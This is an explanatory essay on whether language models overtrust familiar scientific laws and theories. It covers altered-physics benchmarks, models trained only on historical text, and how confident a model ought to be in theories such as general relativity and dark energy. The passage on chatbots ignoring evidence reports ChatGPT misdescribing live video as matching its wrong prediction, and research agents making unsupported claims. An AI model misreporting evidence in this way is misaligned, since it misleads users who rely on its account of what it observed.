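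Another version of the test better checks whether models keep using the familiar law when the data contradict it. It gives the model both formulas, so the model only has to use the data to determine which one applies. With no data, GPT-6 Astra never chose the altered classical law. The table shows how often models predicted accurately after four measurements.

| Model | Real law applied | Altered law applied |
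|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 87% | 40% |

Four measurements were always enough to overcome the strongest models' preference for the familiar law. The weaker models handled the same measurements well when the familiar law was true but often failed when it wasn't. This is fairly good evidence that the weaker models stick to familiar laws even when the data contradict them, though longer formulas may have caused some of the errors.

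The remaining 24 pairs help test whether altered laws are also harder to write down. They start from results published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after most of the models' knowledge cutoffs. Those models can't have memorized the laws, so they should favor the real versions much less. With four measurements and no formulas given, the models still wrote down the real law about twice as often as the altered one (17% against 9%). Some of that gap may come from general knowledge of physics, which helps more with real laws. But the alterations also make formulas longer by adding exponents and interactions, and this probably explains part of the collapse on classical laws too. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments on these newer laws, it predicted accurately in 100% of runs with the real version and 99% with the altered one.

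### Noticing that something is wrong

DiscoverPhysics opens with a warning that the laws of physics may differ from ours, and SciGame's instructions contain a similar one. Scientists rarely get such a warning. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models without one. Its system, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and tells it only to explore freely and report what it learns. One version of the room follows ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 changes one law. In one of these, heavier objects fall more slowly.

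A discovery counted only if the model described the altered law correctly, including when it applies, and supported every claim in its report with experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also described the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra's reports almost always passed that check but usually described only part of the law. In one case, it showed that two red balls attracted each other but not how the force depended on distance.

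Some models saw the anomaly but continued with their original plans. In one version of the room, a steady force pushes a red ball north, but the force pauses for a while whenever the model pushes or throws something. GPT-6 Astra noticed the ball start moving again by itself, dropped its planned test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and did not change its plan. GPT-6 Astra tended to stop early, however, using about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500 and sometimes leaving questions unresolved.

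When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, an increase of only five successes in 42 runs. The clue may have helped more than the warning did. The model still didn't discover most of the laws, so its initial reliance on ordinary physics explains only part of its difficulty.

The room with ordinary physics tests for the opposite error. Yang and colleagues rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1%) because the model claimed that a law was altered when it wasn't or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. DeepSeek Flash concluded that a gray floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 accounted for six of the 13, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had none. The same models that found no altered laws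 could therefore report anomalies where there were none. Training models to be more suspicious of known physics might lead to more discoveries, but probably also to more false alarms.

### Ignoring results in the laboratory

Chatbots can fail to use evidence they are shown. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a YouTuber who asked ChatGPT what happens if you hold a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. It predicted that the loose end would swing down. He then showed it live video of himself easily holding the pen level with one hand, and it answered, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." Gemini and Grok had similar trouble. A calculation like the one for OPERA can't justify this answer, because the chatbot misreported the evidence instead of giving it little weight.

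In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in research tasks, such as identifying the chemicals in a solution. The AI agents could run experiments, mostly in simulation but sometimes on real equipment such as an atomic force microscope. The researchers labelled each step of 619 tasks. According to Science News, the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time.

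The 68% is less serious than it sounds because a single lapse in a long task is enough to count. An agent with a 10% chance of ignoring the evidence at each of 11 steps would do so at least once in 69% of tasks. An agent can also reasonably ignore a result it has read if the result is irrelevant or probably faulty.

The 26% is more worrying, but its meaning depends on what the researchers counted. Wiemann and colleagues cite it as the share of all runs in which the agent revised a belief because of evidence against it. If that is right, the other 74% include runs where the agent met no contradictory evidence, and agents that did meet it revised their beliefs more than 26% of the time. The study also used three language models in two kinds of agent, and didn't test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Most leading models of late 2026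 are reasoning models, and GPT-6 Astra's results in SciGame suggest that they use contradictory evidence much better, at least when the measurements are clean.

### A strong prior in an invented world

A model that trusts familiar laws too much for a simulated world may trust them about the right amount for ours. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.999 in the familiar law, then sees evidence that is 100 times as probable under a particular altered law as under the familiar one. Its credence in the altered law should rise from 0.001 to 0.09, so it will still answer that the familiar law holds. Now suppose the altered law is true in half of the simulated worlds. A model that knew this would start at 0.5, and the same evidence would raise its credence to 0.99. Both models would update correctly, but the first would fail the test because of its starting credence.

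This defense applies fairly well to LongChang, since nobody told the models that the physics might be different. It applies less well to DiscoverPhysics and SciGame, whose instructions included that warning. It also can't excuse a model that keeps to the familiar law despite repeated clear contradictions, because enough good evidence should overcome any prior short of certainty. The weaker models in SciGame come closest to doing this, since the two laws gave clearly different predictions and the measurements had no random error.

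SciGame also differs from real science because its measurements contain no error, so a strange reading always means a strange law. DiscoverPhysics adds some random noise to its measurements, but its instruments have no hidden faults either. A model that learned to believe every reading would score well in these worlds, but it would also have accepted the faulty 2011 measurement that showed neutrinos travelling faster than light.

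A better test would change a law in a known share of the simulated worlds, give an instrument a hidden fault in a larger share, and leave the rest normal. Researchers would tell the model these shares, ask for its credence in each explanation after every result, and calculate its Brier score. They could also check whether the model looked for evidence to distinguish between the explanations, for example by repeating a surprising measurement with a different clock.

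## Can models trained only on old texts show whether such confidence is earned?

Researchers can check a model's confidence against history, as well as against simulated worlds whose laws they wrote. The physicists of 1900 had theories of light, heat, gravity and matter, and we know how most of those theories have fared since. A historical model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen past date, so it should pick up the theories of its period much as today's models pick up ours. Researchers could ask such a model how sure it is of each theory, then compare its answers with how the theories fared later. This could show whether learning from a period's literature makes a model more confident than that period's theories deserved.

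A current model asked to answer as if the year were 1900 has already read how things turned out, though using one would be much cheaper than training a model only on old texts. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) may illustrate the problem. It used GPT-4.1 to propose astronomy research questions from the literature up to a cutoff date, then checked later papers to see what became of them. One system produced questions that hit on a later-refuted premise in only two of 200 tries. Both were at the 2010 cutoff, the one era whose reversals GPT-4.1 had certainly read about. Two cases could easily be chance, but hindsight is just as good an explanation, and the same doubt would affect any test of 1900 physics on a model that knows about Einstein.

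### Models from 1900, 1913 and 1930

Researchers have therefore trained historical models from scratch. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie-1930 on text through 1930 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026), because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

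Luo and colleagues compared the three models on school science questions and on 1,744 historical events between 1700 and 2025. To get credit for an event, a model had to add something correct to the description in the question. Events before the cutoff test what a model knows, and events after it test whether later text leaked into the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Science questions right | Earlier events known | Later events known |
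|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 37% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the models before any training on instructions, and the event scores are for versions trained to answer questions. Guessing would get about 25% of the science questions right, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 77%.

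The low leakage figures are less reassuring than they look, because these models recall so little of what they were trained on. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events from before its cutoff, so it would probably have missed most later events even if its training text had covered them. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, its training text covered about 3% of the later events (0.6% divided by 20.3%), compared with 1.7% for talkie-1930. The true share could be lower, because a model can sometimes guess a detail from the description, or higher, because a model is less likely to recall a fact from one leaked page than a fact that appears in a thousand books.

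Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The catalog can date every volume of a series by the year the series began, so the training data included volumes from decades after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and that the 13-billion-parameter model can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

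*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose training text was supposed to end at 1840. A program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules hadn't checked for. The search still found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this material, so passing such tests doesn't prove that the training text was free of later writing.

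### Whether old text changes what a model believes

A model can imitate the style of a medieval astronomer without placing the Earth at the center of the universe. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) tried to separate the style from the cosmology. The first experiment used a very small model trained on general English text, from which De Bernardis had filtered out astronomy as far as possible. De Bernardis then trained a copy of the model further on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other authors from before Copernicus, who argued in the sixteenth century that the Earth goes around the Sun. The test used 112 sentence openings, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backward, and both versions completed each opening 15 times.

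After the extra training, the small model clearly put the Earth at the center in 1.9% of its completions, down from 3.3%. The share of completions with no clear position rose from 41% to 55%, and the share with at least one phrase such as "it seems" or "according to" rose from 11.6% to 20.2%.

De Bernardis then gave the same extra training to Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model that had already learned that the Earth goes around the Sun. Another language model judged the answers.

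| Qwen2.5-7B's completions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explained things in premodern terms, such as celestial spheres | 31–35% | 65% |
| Put the Earth at the center | 8% | 16% |
| Had the Earth moving or the Sun at the center | 21% | 3% |
| Put the Earth at the center, among the premodern completions only | 24% | 24% |

The range in the first row reflects two different figures in the paper. De Bernardis concludes that the training mainly changed the style of explanation. Twice as many completions put the Earth at the center because about twice as many used premodern terms, and the geocentric share of those premodern completions stayed the same. The conclusion fits the geocentric answers, but the training reduced heliocentric answers more than it suggests. Even among premodern completions, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, with vague answers replacing most of them. Within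 this group, the model became less likely to state the modern view but no more likely to defend the old one.

The hedging in old texts matters most for measuring a historical model's confidence. Medieval scholars often wrote "it seems" as a matter of style, so a model that imitates them will look doubtful however confident it is. A model trained on the confident textbooks of 1900 could look too sure for the same reason.

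### Inventing a theory and doubting one

Much of the interest in historical models comes from the harder challenge of rediscovering a famous breakthrough from what people knew beforehand. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes testing whether AI systems can do this. In the full version, experts choose the breakthrough and give the system only earlier knowledge. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to the historical discovery or better. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

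*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes a similar experiment by Hla with GPT-1900. Hla gave the model observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it failed most of the time, and it usually imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena fit together. Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because books from before 1900 discussed Newton's theory that light consists of particles.

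GPT-1900 generally favored classical ideas over the later, correct ones, and extra training on old physics texts strengthened the preference. This is about as close as research has come to a finding about a historical model's confidence in theories. It fits the worry that models absorb convictions from the literature they learn from, but it doesn't show that the model was overconfident. A model would prefer the ether whether its credence in it was 0.51 or 0.99. A sensible physicist with the evidence of 1900 might also have preferred most of the classical ideas.

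Some versions of GPT-1900 are unsuitable for measuring that confidence. According to the description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain results like the photoelectric effect. Whoever picked those results knew which ones had overturned classical physics, so any doubts the model expresses after this training come partly from hindsight. The training may still be a reasonable way to look for new ideas.

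In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are in principle unable to pass the Einstein test. Zahavy grants that models are good at finding patterns in data and deriving consequences from premises, but denies that they can invent the premises. When Einstein began to work on gravity in 1907, Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, the orbit of Mercury, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks Einstein got further by imagining physical situations, such as free fall, and that an AI system would need a realistic model of the physical world to do the same.

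Zahavy gives a plausible account of why more data wouldn't have led to general relativity, but it doesn't establish that a language model could never have discovered the theory. Models have since found mathematical constructions that experts thought impossible. Those results don't refute Zahavy, because they didn't require new axioms, but they are a reason to be cautious about claiming what models can't do. GPT-1900's failures don't establish such a limit either, because a model that gets 37% on school science was never likely to discover relativity.

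Zahavy also acknowledges that an AI system looking for inconsistencies could have noticed that Maxwell's constant speed of light doesn't fit with Newton's absolute time, but adds that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix". A well-calibrated model only needs to identify the error, which is easier than inventing a new theory. An astronomer in 1900 could have thought Newton's theory was probably not exactly true without having any idea of curved spacetime, and a historical model could do the same and still fail the Einstein test. A model could also invent the right theory and still be far too confident in it, or in several wrong ones.

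Some evidence suggests that models can find weak points without knowing the outcome. A second system in the astronomy study looked for tensions between published findings. In 3 to 6 of every 50 tries at each of the four cutoffs, its questions identified premises that astronomers later refuted. The rate was 5 in 50 at the last cutoff, which was about when GPT-4.1's training text ended. A few papers from early 2024 might still have revealed the answers, so this is only moderately good evidence.

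### How to test a period's confidence

No published study appears to have asked a historical model for its credences in the theories of its time. Such a study is possible with existing models, though how much it could teach us would depend on its design.

Researchers would first need a list of theories drawn up without hindsight, since a list of famous failures or modern favorites would decide the result in advance. They could choose five widely used textbooks in each of several fields, from the ten years before the cutoff, and take every theory that at least three of the five present as established. For a cutoff of 1900, the list would probably include the ether and the conservation of energy, along with many theories that few people now remember. The theories that lasted are as important as the ones that fell, because without them a model could score well by doubting everything.

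They would then turn each theory into four claims: that it is exactly true, that it is approximately true in stated respects, that the things it posits exist, and that it is accurate within a tested domain. The existence claims would probably be the most informative, because nearly all the exact-truth claims from 1900 would now count as false and nearly all the accuracy claims as true.

People in 1900 seldom wrote that they were 80% sure of a theory, so a model trained on their books has little basis for stating its confidence as a percentage. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" after each claim. They would have to average over many wordings, including negative ones, because these probabilities depend heavily on the preceding text. They could then check the probabilities against simple claims that people in 1900 already knew to be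 true or false. If only 70% of the claims to which the model gave 0.9 were true, its 0.9 would have to be read as 0.7. Questions that experts openly disputed at the time, such as the age of the Earth, would show whether the model distinguishes disputed claims from settled ones.

Training models with several cutoff dates would show how their confidence changes as evidence comes in. A model trained on texts up to 1913 should be less sure of the ether than one trained on texts up to 1900. A few years can greatly change how plausible a theory should seem. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes a rule that gives theories higher priors if they fit the principles of established physics. The rule would have strongly disfavored general relativity given the physics of 1900, but would have favored it by 1915, after special relativity.

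The models being compared should differ only in the dates of their training text, but so far most also differ in other ways. *gpt1905 d34*, whose training text stops just before special relativity, has the same design and size as GPT-1900 but was trained on nearly twice as much text. Some models built for other purposes are better matched. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes TiMaGPT, a series of twelve English models of the same size with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Liu trained three small models of classical Chinese on text from different periods, using the same design and training schedule.

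Researchers should give each theory the same amount of time to fail before scoring it. A theory from 1875 has had 150 years and one from 1930 fewer than 100, so they might score every theory 90 years after the cutoff. They would also have to judge the theories by today's science, although its reliability is part of what is in question. Few people expect a rejected theory such as the ether to return, but some of the surviving theories may still fail, so the test would tend to make the old confidence look better founded than it was.

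### How many theories the test would need

Suppose a historical model gives each of 20 theories a credence of 0.95, when each has an 80% chance of lasting. We should expect four to fail. But if the theories are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, and the chance that exactly one fails is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or 5.8%. So about 7% of the time, at least 19 of the 20 theories would last, and the overconfident model would look well calibrated.

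Smaller errors are much harder to detect. The table shows how often 5% or fewer of the theories would fail, a result that would make a credence of 0.95 look right.

| Independent theories | If each has an 80% chance of lasting | If each has a 90% chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | 6% |

Twenty independent theories would still be enough to expose gross overconfidence. If each had only an even chance of lasting, at most one would fail only about once in 50,000 times. But it would take about a hundred to tell fairly reliably whether a credence of 0.95 or 0.90 was deserved, and probably no period had a hundred independent major theories.

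The theories of 1900 depended on one another. Physicists used the ether to explain light, electricity and magnetism, so a single discovery could bring down several theories at once. Suppose the 20 theories form four groups of five, and each group stands or falls together with an 80% chance of lasting. The chance that nothing fails is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Seeing at most one failure would favor a deserved credence of 0.95 over one of 0.80 by nearly 11 to 1 if the theories were independent, but by only 2 to 1 with the four groups.

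More cutoff dates wouldn't solve this. If models with cutoffs of 1875, 1900 and 1905 all assign too high a probability to the ether, they are repeating the same mistake. Including chemistry, geology, biology and medicine would help more, since the rejection of the ether theory had little to do with theories of disease. Researchers could also use narrower theoretical claims, such as what causes a particular illness, but the results would apply less directly to whole theories.

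### How leaks and weak models would distort the score

Even a few leaks could ruin such a small test. Suppose a model gives all 20 theories a credence of 0.95, and four of them are later overturned. Its Brier score is 0.18. Now suppose that, for three of those four theories, a later footnote or preface leaked into the training text and lowered the model's credence to 0.3. Its Brier score improves to 0.06, so the leaks alone make the model look much better at judging theories.

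Leaks are also more likely for these theories than for an average historical event, because writers on old science like to mention its famous mistakes and modern editors add notes about them. A leakage rate below 1% on general events is therefore weak evidence that these theories haven't leaked. A better check would be to search the training text for later discussions of each theory on the list, using words that the cleaning rules didn't use, as Liu did. Researchers could then leave out any theory with a match.

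Training a historical model to answer questions can also introduce modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues used a Claude model to rate talkie's answers, which they acknowledge inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by building TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely from words in a passage written before 1913. Using the models as they were before any such training would be safer for a test of credences, since comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" doesn't require a conversational model.

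Another problem is that a weak model's confidence may reflect how often a phrase appears in its training text and have little to do with the evidence. TypewriterLM's mix of training text makes this worse, since nearly 98% of it is library books on every subject and only 0.13% is Royal Society papers. Its answers about the ether may reflect popular books more than the work of the physicists who were testing the theory.

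Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, with the same design and the same amount of computing. Comparing the two could help separate the effect of old text from the effect of a weak model. Researchers could ask the twin about today's theories the same way they ask talkie about those of 1930. If the twin were equally sure of theories that experts now dispute and theories they consider settled, a similar result from talkie would be weak evidence about 1930. Larger models should do better on this check. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one comparable to GPT-3, and they estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

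## How confident should a model be in a given theory?

People ask models about scientific theories, so a model has to decide how confident to be in them. Nobody has yet run the historical tests that might show how much confidence a period's theories deserve. A model could match the experts' confidence, lower it based on their field's track record, believe only selected parts of a theory, or rely on the theory's predictions without believing it. Each policy suits some claims and fails badly on others.

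### Four policies compared

When experts have far more evidence than anyone else, it is hard for a model to do better than match their confidence. Microbiologists are nearly certain that germs cause infectious diseases, and a model that is equally certain will rarely mislead a patient. The main objection is that the model would repeat any mistake the experts share, as it would have in 1880, when physicists were nearly certain that light travels through an ether.

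A model can correct for shared mistakes if it has data on how often claims of the same kind have failed. Suppose researchers are 95% sure of their first reports of a treatment's effect, but only 60% of such reports hold up. A model that assigns each report a 60% chance of holding up will be better calibrated than one that copies the researchers' confidence. This correction works best in fields like medicine, which have many comparable findings.

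Deep theories have no such record to base a discount on. Physicists have had only two widely accepted theories of gravity since the seventeenth century, so nobody can calculate a useful failure rate. When a better theory does replace an old one, a pessimist becomes more confident that the truth is still something nobody has thought of, while an optimist becomes less confident of that because one wrong candidate is gone. Ruhmkorff argues that no rule of probability requires either reaction, since nobody had given the new theory a prior probability.

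Selective belief suits theories that combine well-tested claims with untested ones, as the wave theory of light did. But it is often clear only in hindsight which parts deserved belief. Alai's *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* gives the example of someone who believes that all swans are white and correctly predicts that the next swan they see in Urbino will be white. They could have made the same prediction from "all European swans are white" or "all swans in Urbino are white". The success doesn't show which of these claims is true, and some Australian swans are black. A model can partly address this problem by considering how many different kinds of test have depended on a given part of a theory. Many kinds of swan-watching in many countries would support a broader claim than a single sighting in Urbino would.

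An engineer who corrects satellite clocks for relativity can rely on the theory's predictions without deciding whether spacetime is really curved. The same approach suits the Copenhagen and many-worlds interpretations of quantum mechanics, since no experiment so far has favored one over the other. It works less well for questions about hidden causes. A patient who asks whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers wants to know whether they do, not just whether doctors predict well by assuming so. A theory's past predictions also give little guidance outside the range where people have tested them, unless the theory is roughly right about the causes.

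Under all four policies, a model trusts well-tested predictions. The policies differ most on whether unobservable things exist. A reasonable way to combine them is to start from the experts' confidence in a precisely worded claim, then lower it where the field has a usable track record that the experts haven't already taken into account. The model can then stay nearly certain about tested predictions while being much less sure of the theory's explanation for them. It has little reason to choose between rival explanations that make the same predictions.

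### Does near-unanimity show that a claim will last?

The philosopher who led the survey about COVID-19 also wrote the most ambitious defense of trusting the experts. In *What is future-proof science?*, the opening chapter of *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Vickers (2022) argues that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of the relevant scientists are willing to call it a scientific fact and their community is large, international and diverse. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned, though a claim that fails it may still be true. Vickers advises people to look only at this agreement and not to try to assess the evidence themselves, because for most claims no individual could master all of it.

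Most geologists believed for decades that continents stay in place, but Vickers denies that geologists ever came close enough to unanimity for this to count as an exception. That seems right, because several prominent geologists defended moving continents throughout the period, including Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa.

Classical physics is a harder case. Nearly every physicist of the 1880s accepted Newton's mechanics, and most accepted the ether. Vickers answers that about 99% of them were men, so the community wasn't diverse, and admits that this may look like an easy way out. It does, because diversity is supposed to help by bringing in people with different assumptions, who catch different mistakes, and the physicists of the time already belonged to rival national schools that disagreed about how electricity works. More women might have helped them find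 the error sooner, but Vickers would need to show why. Also, if mostly male communities don't count, hardly any claim could have passed the test before the late twentieth century, so the perfect record covers only a few decades.

That record is also fairly small. Alai reports that Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the standard long ago. Suppose they were a random sample of independent claims, which is a generous assumption because Vickers picked them as good examples. If 5% of such claims eventually failed, there would still be a 21% chance that all 30 survived. If 10% failed, the chance would be 4%. The record is therefore evidence against a high failure rate, but it can't by itself justify a credence of 0.999.

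Vickers argues that near-unanimity among scientists is a sign of truth because science rewards people for finding mistakes, so if a claim were still open to doubt, more than 5% of scientists would doubt it. But he concedes that scientists also follow one another, and in the end he relies on the historical record. Alai tries to give a better reason, based on risky predictions. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams predicted Neptune's position to within one degree, and a random guess would come that close only once in 180 tries. Alai concludes that the parts of Newton's theory they needed for the prediction have only a 1 in 180 chance of being false.

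This calculation leaves out the base rate. If only one candidate theory in 1,000 were true in the relevant parts, about five or six false ones would make the same prediction by luck, and a successful theory would have only a 15% chance of being true. Alai replies that scientists don't choose theories at random and have reliable ways of finding true ones. That may well be so, but the calculation was supposed to show how reliable those ways are.

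Vickers's test is still useful for precisely worded claims. One of his examples is that South America split from Africa between 120 and 160 million years ago, which geologists can check in many ways. Overstated claims fail the test. Few physicists would call it a fact that general relativity is exactly true, because most expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace it. When a large and varied field is nearly unanimous, a model has good reason for a credence above 0.95. A much higher credence should also depend on the direct evidence.

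### Four cases

The ranges in this table are illustrative. They are rough judgments, and a careful reader could defend somewhat different ones.

| Theory or claim | Exactly true | Approximately true in stated respects | What it posits exists | Accurate where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents move on plates | Below 0.01 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.99 |
| General relativity | Below 0.05 | Above 0.99 | Curved spacetime: 0.6–0.95 | Above 0.999 |
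| Standard cosmological model | Below 0.02 | Above 0.99 | Dark matter: 0.8–0.95; constant dark energy: 0.25–0.75 | Above 0.99 |
| Vitamin E pills prevent heart disease (as judged in 1997) | Below 0.05 | 0.2–0.5 | Proposed mechanism: 0.1–0.4 | 0.8–0.95 |

**The continents.** The continents have moved thousands of kilometers, and this is as close to certain as anything in science. Geologists' description of the Earth's outer shell as a set of rigid plates is less exact, because plates bend and crumple near their edges. In an article for The Conversation, *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Vickers points out that instruments can now track the continents' movement as it happens. Satellite positioning shows Africa and South America separating by 3 to 4 centimeters a year. At that speed they would have moved roughly 4,000 to 5,000 kilometers apart in 130 million years,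 which is about the distance between the coasts that once fitted together.

All four policies therefore give nearly the same answer today, though they would have differed in 1940. A model that matched most geologists then would have given low credence to the idea that continents move, and one that trusted the consensus less because the field was young would have been less wrong. Today, credence in that idea could fall a lot only if several independent ways of measuring the movement turned out to share an error.

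**General relativity.** No experiment has found a repeatable failure of general relativity, in tests ranging from clocks on satellites to collisions between black holes. A model should be nearly certain that the theory is accurate in that range, but give a probability below 0.05 that it is exactly true. Its equations give infinite densities inside black holes, and physicists have not managed to combine it with quantum theory in a way that experiments support. The field's history, though short, also suggests that the theory is not exactly true, since Newton's theory was accurate almost everywhere anyone had tested it and still proved inexact.

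The policies disagree most about curved spacetime. Someone who matches the experts will find that many physicists treat it as real, while many specialists in quantum gravity expect it to arise from something deeper. A selective realist might believe only the equations. The range of 0.6 to 0.95 is wide mostly because the word "exists" is ambiguous. Temperature exists even though it comes from the motion of molecules, and if spacetime can exist in the same way, the credence should be near the top of the range.

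In the **standard cosmological model**, the universe has been expanding for about 13.8 billion years from a hot, dense state. Most of its matter is dark matter, which nobody has seen directly, and dark energy is making the expansion speed up. The model assumes that the density of dark energy never changes, an assumption that has been in some doubt since 2024.

Much of the evidence comes from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies. Galaxies tend to be separated by a characteristic distance, which astronomers use as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) measured this distance using more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. The standard model fits the DESI measurements well on their own, but the parameter values that fit them best are in mild tension with those from the cosmic microwave background, the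 oldest light in the universe. A model in which dark energy changes over time fits the two sets of data together better.

The preference for changing dark energy was 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a preference that strong about once in 500 times. Abdul Karim and colleagues then added measurements of supernovae (exploding stars), and the preference ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma depending on which of three supernova collections they used. A preference of 4.2 sigma would arise by chance about once in 37,000 times.

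*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest figure fell to about 3.2 sigma after other researchers recalibrated the collection behind it, though the two figures use slightly different statistics. Corrections to the other two collections raised the preference from 2.8 to 3.2 sigma in one and lowered it from 3.8 to 3.4 in the other. The three results are now closer together, which makes a simple mistake in one collection a less likely explanation for the preference.

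*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combined data from the complete Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, with data from DESI and the microwave background. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) used more information about how DESI's galaxies cluster. Camilleri and colleagues (2026) merged two of the supernova collections into one with 2,884 supernovae.

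| Data | Preference for changing dark energy |
|---|---|
| DESI galaxies alone | Not significant |
| DESI and the microwave background | 2.8–3.1 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI and the microwave background | 3.0 sigma |
| The same data with any one kind left out | 2.3–3.2 sigma |
| Merged supernovae, galaxy distances and the microwave background | 3.1 sigma |

These results share most of their data, so they count for much less than independent confirmations would. Abbott and colleagues call the preference for changing dark energy weak. A Bayesian comparison by Camilleri and colleagues also gives it only weak support, even though their other method gives 3.1 sigma. The two methods can differ because a model with changing dark energy has two extra adjustable numbers and could have fitted many other results, so it gets less credit in the Bayesian comparison for fitting this one.

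The fitted change is also an odd one. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is −1 if the density is constant. They let it vary as

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Camilleri and colleagues find w₀ = −0.86 and wₐ = −0.60. With those values, w was below −1 until the universe reached about 77% of its present size, and has been above −1 since. The density of dark energy would have risen until roughly 3.5 billion years ago and then begun to fall. Abbott and colleagues note that the simplest theories of a changing dark energy, with a single field, can't produce this. On the other hand, they point out that the constant version has a serious problem of its own, because its value is many orders of magnitude smaller than a simple estimate from quantum theory.

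Someone who weighs these considerations might start with a credence between 0.5 and 0.9 that dark energy is constant. If the new data are about three times as probable under a changing dark energy, that credence should fall to between 0.25 and 0.75. A factor of three is only one reading of "weak", and a hidden error in the measurements would lower it. Experts also differ, and *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

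The field's record is a reason not to be too attached to the constant version of dark energy. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) recounts that "missing energy" was still a niche idea in 1997, when only a few dozen people had signed up for a workshop on it. Observations of supernovae made it mainstream the next year. But none of this threatens the claim that the universe expanded from a hot, dense state, and a model would be badly wrong to cite the trouble over dark energy as a reason to doubt the Big Bang.

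A model's knowledge cutoff also matters for dark energy. Training text that ended in the summer of 2025 would include the 4.2 sigma result but not the recalibration. A model trained on it should give the date of its information and, if it can, search for newer results. According to Techno-Science's *5 years of observations for an incredibly detailed 3D map*, DESI completed its originally planned survey in April 2026 and will keep observing until the end of 2028, so better evidence is coming.

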